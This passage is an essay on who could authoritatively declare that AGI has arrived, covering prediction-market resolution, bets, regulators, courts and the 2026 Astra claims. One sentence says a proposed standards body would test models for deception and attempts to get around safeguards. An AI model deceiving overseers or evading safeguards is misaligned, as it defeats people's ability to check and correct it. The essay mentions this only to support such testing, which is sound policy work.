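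The reward is supposed to make people vote honestly, on the theory that each voter will expect the others to choose the true answer. This works when the truth is obvious, but otherwise voters have a reason to choose whatever they think the majority will choose, which may depend on rumours or on how the largest holders seem likely to vote.

Token holders may also have bet on the question they are judging. In early June 2026, ClearMarket showed the Polymarket question at 12%, so a "yes" share cost about 12 cents and would pay a dollar if the question resolved "yes". A token holder who had spent $12,000 on those shares would collect $100,000 if the vote was "yes". The small penalty for voting with the minority would hardly discourage them from voting for their own bet.

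The best-known complaint about this system involves a bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. According to a16z crypto, people bet more than $200 million on the question. Several news outlets described what he wore to a NATO summit as a suit, and the market initially resolved to "yes". Token holders disputed this, and the answer became "no". Deciding whether a jacket is part of a suit is much easier than deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent, but the decision still led people to suspect the judges. a16z crypto is a venture capital firm that invests in crypto, and its article proposes technical remedies, so the firm has some interest in making the problem look serious.

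Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column on forecasting, was less worried and judged that the disputed resolutions "were handled as well as possible". It also defended insider trading, which hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate for everyone else. That defence assumes that the insider knows the outcome in advance, and it is much weaker when the insider can vote on the outcome. The same blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complained that prediction markets and Metaculus were "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". This complaint is compatible with the column's judgement if most of the trouble comes from the wording, not the judges.

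Traders dispute the wording of rules even when they bet play money. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, they argued about whether a model had to exist before the competition or could take the same problems afterwards. One trader favoured the looser reading in principle but accepted that a strict one would delay the payout. They agreed that Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who had their own bet on the subject, should decide, and one trader hoped for an unambiguous statement from either.

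### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor took more care over their judges when they bet in 2002 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, payable to charity. Kurzweil thinks a computer will pass, and the bet is still open.

Under their terms, three judges each interview four candidates (one computer and three people) for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

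The ranking limits how far a biased judge can help the computer. A judge who wanted Kurzweil to win could declare every candidate human, but would still have to rank them. The judges don't know which candidate is the computer, so they can't easily favour it unless they have already identified it. Token holders deciding an AGI question wouldn't have this difficulty, because they would know which answer paid them.

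Kurzweil and Kapor each sit, or appoint someone to sit, on the three-person committee that administers the test, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which runs the site that hosts the bet, chooses. This arrangement resembles the arbitration panel that Microsoft and OpenAI might have set up, except that anyone can read the bet's terms.

Small differences in scoring could still produce opposite verdicts. Manifold's *AGI When?* will resolve to the year in which a system exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". It suggests using the criteria from either the Kurzweil–Kapor bet or a Metaculus question by the researcher Matthew Barnett. Under Barnett's rule, a machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the people taking part. If three judges each ranked the machine above just one of three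 people, it would meet Barnett's standard, since one in three is more than 20%, but it would fail the ranking in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Manifold's traders could then disagree about which of the two tests applied.

### How tightly to write the rule

A precise rule leaves a judge little to decide, but a system can meet it without being what the rule's author had in mind. An AI that chatted convincingly, passed the SAT and learned one Atari game would count as weakly general on Metaculus even if it could not learn a new job. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that Metaculus's harder question, on strong AGI, has the same defect at 76%, though only seven people had traded, so the figure means little. The Manifold market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which is the kind of judgment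 that Metaculus's criteria were supposed to replace.

Loose rules have the opposite problem. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required industry experts to agree that the milestone had been reached, without saying which experts or how many. One commenter refused to bet because industry experts are "biased". Another trader pointed to different requirements, betting "no" because of the Atari game and the need for a unified system.

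The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has tried to make expert agreement the criterion. It asks its panelists whether most of them will eventually agree that AGI exists. Its definition is demanding, since the system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the answer doesn't depend on an old contest still being held or a developer agreeing to test its system on an Atari game. The panelists can consider whatever evidence exists at the time, including kinds nobody anticipated when the institute wrote the question.

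That makes the question likely to stay useful, and a majority of a large panel is harder to influence than a committee of three. But the answer then depends on who is on the panel. If 51 of 100 members agreed that AGI existed, and two of them retired and were replaced by sceptics, the panel's answer would change to no. Many of the people qualified to join will have worked for AI companies or built careers on warning about them. A panelist who forecasts the result may also vote on it later, which gives them at least a small reason to vote for the outcome they predicted.

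The choice of rule can change a forecast by decades. In June 2026 the institute reported that its median expert expected the panel to agree around 2050, if it agreed before 2100. The following month, the forecast was 2032 for Metaculus's harder question and 2028 for its easier one. Some of the gap between the two sites exists because different people answered, but the two Metaculus dates also differ by four years. Anyone who writes one of these questions into a contract or a law is choosing among those dates, probably without meaning to.

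## The view that a public or industry-wide authority should decide

The main argument for giving the decision to a public authority is that people cannot opt out of sharing an economy with a new AI system, whereas they can decline to bet on a forecasting question if they dislike its wording. Because its power comes from law, a public authority can rule on companies that never agreed to its role and take account of people who are not party to any agreement. For example, Amazon had a commercial interest in the verdict of the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned but no right to address it, though a regulator could have heard Amazon's side.

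A public authority usually has to publish its reasons too. OpenAI never explained how its evidence on Astra met the Critical criterion's requirement of "many" systems. A regulator with the same evidence would have had to explain why it was enough, and OpenAI could have challenged the explanation in court.

The usual objections are that companies capture their regulators, that governments are too slow, and that officials don't understand the technology. These objections apply to some authorities much more than others. A more basic limitation is that hardly any of the authorities that exist, or that people have proposed, have the job of ruling on AGI:

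| Body | What it can declare | Could it rule on AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body (proposed) | That a model is "Frontier-class", and later that it is fit for release | Not as proposed |
| European Commission | That a general-purpose model has systemic risk | No |
| California's verifiers and auditors | Findings on safety, risk and compliance with state law | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whether a company's internal controls work | No |
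| UN scientific panel | Nothing binding | It could publish an opinion |
| Courts | Whatever a case before them depends on | Yes, if a contract or law made the case depend on it |

A legislature could write a definition of AGI into law and name a body to apply it. But it would first have to choose a definition, and the same model can qualify as AGI under some definitions and not others.

### Hassabis's standards body

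In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose an American standards body for the most capable models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

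The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each, and a model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class". It would then test these models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it came from abroad or was open source.

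A public or industry-wide authority would write the criterion instead of individual developers. Anthropic, for example, could no longer decide alone what its models had to do to reach a capability level, or change the threshold as its models approached it.

But Hassabis also wants the body to update its thresholds regularly as AI improves, which makes "Frontier-class" a relative label. Suppose the threshold is 70% on some set of tests and a model scores 75%. If the body raises the threshold to 85% a year later, the same model would no longer qualify and, under Hassabis's proposal, would be exempt from the process, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Hassabis does not explain whether a model would keep the label after earning it. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but it would eventually cover the startups and academics he wants to leave alone.

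In the same essay, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and says it is probably only a few years away. He does not ask the standards body to decide when it has arrived. The body could presumably add an AGI threshold to its benchmarks, but it would have to settle the disputes about tests and pass marks that ARC Prize avoids by refusing to set a threshold.

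Industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs well-paid specialists and a great deal of computing power. This funding is a reasonable answer to the objection that public bodies lack expertise. The US government has had trouble providing that expertise itself. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. If having worked for a leading developer disqualifies people, the government loses many of the people who know the most about leading models.

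Industry funding strengthens the objection about capture, however, and FINRA's record gives critics some evidence. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. A former FINRA head of enforcement has complained that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

The most relevant part of FINRA's record is its handling of the "restricted" label, which it can apply to high-risk brokerages to warn investors. According to SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities litigation, FINRA did not apply the label to any brokerage in the first year it had that power, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG used only public information and has clients who sue brokerages, so its count may be too high. But even if it was wrong about most of the 13, FINRA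 still failed to use a power that would have embarrassed its members.

An AI standards body might behave differently, because "Frontier-class" would be partly a compliment. Hassabis expects the designation to carry prestige. A body that depended on the leading developers would probably give their models that label willingly, but it would face pressure when it had to fail one of them on safety.

A standards body could also favour its funders by being too strict with everyone else. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Hassabis's exemption for smaller models reduces this danger, as would open-source representatives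 on the board. But he does not specify who would appoint the board or how a developer could appeal against a decision. FINRA's members can appeal its disciplinary decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. An AI developer would need a similar right, particularly if its competitors funded the standards body.

Hassabis wrote that developers would submit models "up to 30 days" before release, so a developer could comply by submitting a model the day before. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to declaring it, even though it had built the model, so an outside body could easily need the full 30 days.

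### From a public body to a private one

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory. Bengio also called for independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

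Hassabis's version was politically possible. He hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Less than a week later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that the SEC would have overseen it. The SEC has long supervised private regulators, but its staff would have been much better able to check the new regulator's procedures than its judgments about a model.

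The plan then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with other large developers, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

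The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that the three companies would create "on their own, without government oversight", by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to the article, it would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit outside auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to others, such as CAISI.

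This would keep FINRA's industry funding but remove the SEC's oversight, which makes FINRA answerable to someone outside the industry. The possible leaders include former officials from both parties. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Well-chosen people would help, but the companies would still be choosing them, and a developer outside the group would have no public body to complain to.

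### The European Union's legal level

European Union law already defines a level for AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides disputes over which models belong in this category.

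A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition would be hard to apply directly, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its provider used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A provider with 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach this total in about 29 days (10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds).

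The procedure then works as follows:

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and, despite the computing power, does not present systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts the argument or rejects it. If it rejects it, the model counts as having systemic risk.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models with this status.

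Computing power is a crude measure of capability, but it has practical advantages. A provider knows the figure before training ends and cannot change it by choosing a different harness. Using it also doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, as the developers' own precautionary rulings do.

A threshold based on computing power can miss capable models, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed to produce them. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI providers. They can warn that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.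 They must give reasons, but the Commission makes the decision. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if there are new reasons, and can also challenge it in the EU's courts.

This arrangement is more complete than the panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract. Anyone can read the criterion and find out who applies it, and a provider that loses knows where to appeal. The public pays for the Commission and its staff, so a provider cannot threaten to stop paying them.

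The Commission still can't use the procedure to declare AGI. Some of the evidence it must consider would be relevant to that judgment, such as how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones and how autonomously it works. But the Commission must also consider how widely businesses use the model, and the Act presumes a high impact once a provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model could therefore be designated partly for its reach, while the designation of a more capable model that had barely been released might depend on other evidence. Considering reach makes sense in a law about risk to society, but the number of customers would be irrelevant under most definitions of AGI.

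The EU's experience gives some support to the complaint that governments are slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. However, the Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold without a new law, so revising the rule should take much less time than writing it did.

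### Verifiers and auditors

California is setting up a system in which the state regulates the private organisations that assess AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

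This division of labour is a sensible response to the shortage of expertise in government. Officials don't need to understand every model if they can tell whether a verifier is competent and honest. It could also be faster, because several verifiers can work at once. But if developers can choose their verifier, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one, so the system depends heavily on whether the state is willing to remove bad verifiers.

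Both laws concern safety, risk or compliance. An organisation could judge a model safe to use without considering whether it was generally intelligent, and another could find that a developer had broken the law with a very limited system.

On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would go further. California would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input".

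To enforce that cap, California would need someone to decide whether a system had reached a particular level of capability. Much would depend on how they interpreted the words "without human input". If an AI system designed its successor and an engineer spent ten minutes approving the plan, a developer could argue that a human had taken part. A regulator would want a test based on how much the human contributed. These are recommendations, so the legislature could still write such a test.

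The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the reports.

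National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or certification process. It names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. An auditor could find no fault with a company's monitoring of a model far beyond human ability, because the accord does not require the auditor to assess how capable the model is.

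In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, approves of letting companies choose auditors who don't need a government licence. It argues that this avoids the rigidity of official licensing, and that the FTC may be able to punish companies that break their public promises. That possibility gives the accord more force than its wording suggests. But a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid one known to be strict, and it can easily keep a vague promise.

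The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says this could be the most important part, because competition law might otherwise discourage them from cooperating on safety. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. For now, it adds little to what the leading developers had already promised.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence and other non-statutory documents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the White House wanted a term that captured the technology's promise and rapid progress. Superintelligence normally means AI far beyond human ability, but officials can now use the term for any AI system, whatever its ability. A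 public mandate lets a government apply such a label without testing anything first.

Fladgate reports that Elon Musk wanted competing laboratories to test one another's models before release. These examiners would have the expertise, but they would also have an interest in delaying a competitor, or in being lenient with one that would soon test their own models.

### The United Nations

A national regulator has limited reach. The body Hassabis proposes could eventually require foreign developers to pass its tests before they sold models in the United States, and Kahn notes that other countries might follow its decisions, as many follow the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions on medicines. But a government that built a model for its own military would not need access to the American market. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security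 purposes.

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them, but they serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. They summarise existing research in reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it. If they concluded that a system was AGI, their opinion would carry weight, but no company or government would have to act on it. The panel's main report is annual, which is slow for judging new systems.

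Some people want international institutions specifically for AGI. In 2025 an expert group led by the futurist Jerome Glenn wrote a report for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The group recommended a global observatory to track progress towards AGI, an international certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. The certification system would establish whether an AGI was secure and trustworthy, but someone would first have to decide that the system was an AGI. The observatory seems better placed to do that, since it would already have been following the evidence.

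Governments have found it easier to agree on testing than on an authority. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to allow some independent testing and work towards common technical standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

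### Musk's request to a judge

Unlike these other bodies, a court has been asked to rule that a model was AGI. On February 29, 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court. In *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), he accused them of breaking an agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, made when he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit. He asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside OpenAI's licence to Microsoft. He wanted the same finding for Q*, which he believed OpenAI was developing, and for other language models in development.

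There are good reasons to take such a question to a court. A judge can compel both sides to produce documents, let each side question the other's experts and publish a decision that a higher court can review. The court would not have needed OpenAI's consent. Musk acknowledged that the licence left the decision to OpenAI's board, but alleged that Altman had chosen the new directors with Microsoft's approval after his own brief removal in November 2023, and that they lacked the AI expertise and independence to decide.

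A judge would probably have known less about AI than the directors, although courts can appoint neutral experts. A larger difficulty was that the licence gave the decision to the board, so a court might have agreed that the board was biased and ordered a fair process without deciding for itself whether GPT-4 was AGI.

Musk's evidence was also thin. He cited GPT-4's results on professional and academic exams, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. OpenAI could have replied that an incomplete AGI is not AGI. Exam results would have been even less persuasive under the 2019 contract's test of economically valuable work. Musk had also founded a competitor, xAI, the year before, so he stood to gain if OpenAI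 lost its most important commercial partner.

OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in its response (Fortune, 2024). The state court classified the case as complex and assigned it to a single judge, according to Local News Matters. Musk withdrew the lawsuit in June 2024, before the court had ruled on GPT-4, and filed another in federal court in August.

The federal case went to trial in April 2026 on different claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury considered whether OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to conclude that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court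 battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk once wanted the court to call GPT-4 AGI, but the verdict rested on events from before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates for his three counts. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives those dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Musk announced that he would appeal the ruling, which concerns when he should have sued.

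The verdict did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, and it shows how easily a court can leave that question unanswered. Almost 27 months passed between the complaint and the verdict, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the meantime. A judge also has no reason to answer the question if the claimant drops the request, runs out of time or wins on another point.

If a court did answer, its ruling would bind the parties to the case and would depend on the document it was interpreting. If a contract defined AGI as the ability to earn $100 billion, a judge could find that a system was AGI based mostly on testimony from accountants. Another judge, applying a contract that used Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, could reach the opposite conclusion about the same system, and each ruling could be correct under its own contract.

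## The view that no arbiter is needed or possible

If a court's ruling on AGI would apply only to the contract in dispute, AGI may not need a judge at all. Some people think AGI has so plainly arrived that a ruling would add nothing. Others doubt that the question "has AGI arrived?" has an answer anyone could certify.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023. They compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Modern machines are far faster than ENIAC, but people still regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it for many kinds of work. The two researchers expected people to see the early chatbots the same way in the future.

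Musser gives more of the reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American. A language model learns only to predict the next word, but to do that well for any text, it has to learn a great deal about the world. People can then ask it for an open-ended range of things. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

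*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a February comment in Nature, makes the fullest case for this view. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them as accepting that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They don't think this matters much, because people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans having general intelligence and pocket calculators lacking it.

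They then remove requirements that no human meets. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, lists these as perfect knowledge, mastery of every task and intelligence beyond the human level. A system also doesn't have to think the way people do. That leaves the kind of evidence people already use to judge one another. They decide whether a colleague understands something by listening to her and watching how she solves problems, without looking inside her head.

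Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They conclude that the leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine, since very few people reach it. For the conversational level, Johnson cites a March 2025 study by other researchers at UC San Diego, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognized the actual humans as human.

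If this is right, AGI may not need a certifier, just as people don't need a certificate of general intelligence before others treat them as intelligent. In both cases, anyone can see and weigh the evidence.

### Replies to the Nature comment

Many of the philosophers who replied under the Daily Nous report were unconvinced. Tim Maudlin objected that a look-up table with a stored answer for every possible question could pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. He thinks good answers are evidence of intelligence only when combined with what we know about where they came from. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

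Maudlin's objection is a good one if the question is whether a model has a mind. It has less force for a contract or a safety rule, because a look-up table that could do every office job would put as many people out of work as a machine that understood what it was doing.

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. But when critics reply that some human tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story thought they had little ground to object to a human standard that they had chosen themselves. They could answer that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, but then a lot depends on who decides which tasks are cognitive.

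The four concede that current models do not form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner thought they had dealt with autonomy too quickly, and replied that a generally intelligent system may need to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, mainly criticizes the question the four asked, and notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because several definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's Charter, explicitly require autonomy.

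People also disagree about whether it matters that language models need far more text than a child does. Chen and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because a chess master who took ten years to get good is no worse a player than one who took one year. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Bach sides with Chollet here against most other people who define AGI.

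The comment also had supporters, including Martin Peterson, who found it convincing and reminded the others that it was a short comment and not a peer-reviewed paper. But even a reader who agrees with all of it should hesitate to conclude that nobody needs an arbiter. People can tell most adults from most children without an exact boundary, and any particular voting age is arbitrary, but elections still need one, and officials to check it. When money or legal duties depend on a vague word, the lack of a natural boundary is a reason to appoint someone to draw one.

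The systems people argue about are the unclear cases. GPT-5 is very good at mathematics but very poor at remembering, and comparing it with a human and a pocket calculator doesn't settle whether it does "almost all" of what a person can do.

### What Brockman and Huang said

In September 2026 two people with far more influence over the industry made similar claims, with much less argument. One was Greg Brockman, who was speaking to reporters at the launch of Astra. According to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, an Israeli report, someone asked him directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and he answered that he personally thought "we're there".

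Someone also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials.

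Brockman gave reasons for his view but no criterion. He told the reporters that AI models could speed up the economy and were now solving mathematical problems that had been open for a century, and he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He came closer to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. There he suggested that a system's ability to learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs is what matters, however it stores its memories.

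In the same interview, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all". He said the threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". Brockman's forecast is about other people's definitions, so he could be right even if Astra met none of the definitions that researchers have written down.

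Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less enthusiastic about the term than the company's president, who used it to introduce Astra. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that a few days before the launch Altman told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" at best, and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

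Jensen Huang made his claim in a short post on X on September 6, which ASCII's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces in English. He noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and described a four-year progression from ChatGPT through o1 to Astra. He then wrote "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI and added that another 400,000 processors were coming. He offered no definition or test. Brockman replied the same day that "we're now moving into the AGI era", again without saying which model had started it.

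### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10 the AGI Society, which publishes a journal and holds a conference on the subject, checked these claims against the public evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by observing that neither man had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". The society therefore gathered tests that researchers had proposed over the years and compared Astra's results with them.

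The tests require very different things. They include Turing's imitation game, the Robot Student Test, the Nilsson Employment Test, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. The society also lists long-standing benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, which a definition limited to cognitive work would exclude.

Astra's scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating whole workflows. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. The society took these results as evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. It also said that AGI has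 no generally accepted empirical test.

Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The society warned readers not to credit Astra with abilities that OpenAI had demonstrated across several systems. But for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its own table relies on results from earlier models, labelled "Prior GPT evidence". It also attributes Brockman's "I do think we're there" to the Stratechery interview, where the remark doesn't appear.

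These are small faults in a useful document. The society has expertise, and its use of many tests made it harder to accuse of picking a convenient one. But it worked only from public evidence, much of which OpenAI had supplied. No known contract, law or betting rule depends on its opinion, so anyone who disliked its comparison could ignore it or publish another.

One of the tests in the comparison comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They proposed ten substantially different tasks and agreed that if a system completed at least eight, that would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to these criteria in his response to Huang. He objected that such a big claim needs a clear definition of AGI and convincing evidence that a system meets it, according to UNIAN's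 *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Business Insider.

Huang could easily have given Marcus the definite criterion he was asking for. At least in this account, Marcus did not insist on his own ten tasks as the only possible criterion, and any definite one would have answered half of his complaint. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, judged Astra by using it. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The lack of creativity would count against Astra under many definitions. The rest of Goertzel's complaint is odder, because most definitions require a system to match people, not to do things people can't.

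### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and which immediately changed what a country with the bomb could do. They expect no such moment for AGI. If a company built a system that met one definition of AGI, the economy would be much the same immediately afterward, because businesses take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology.

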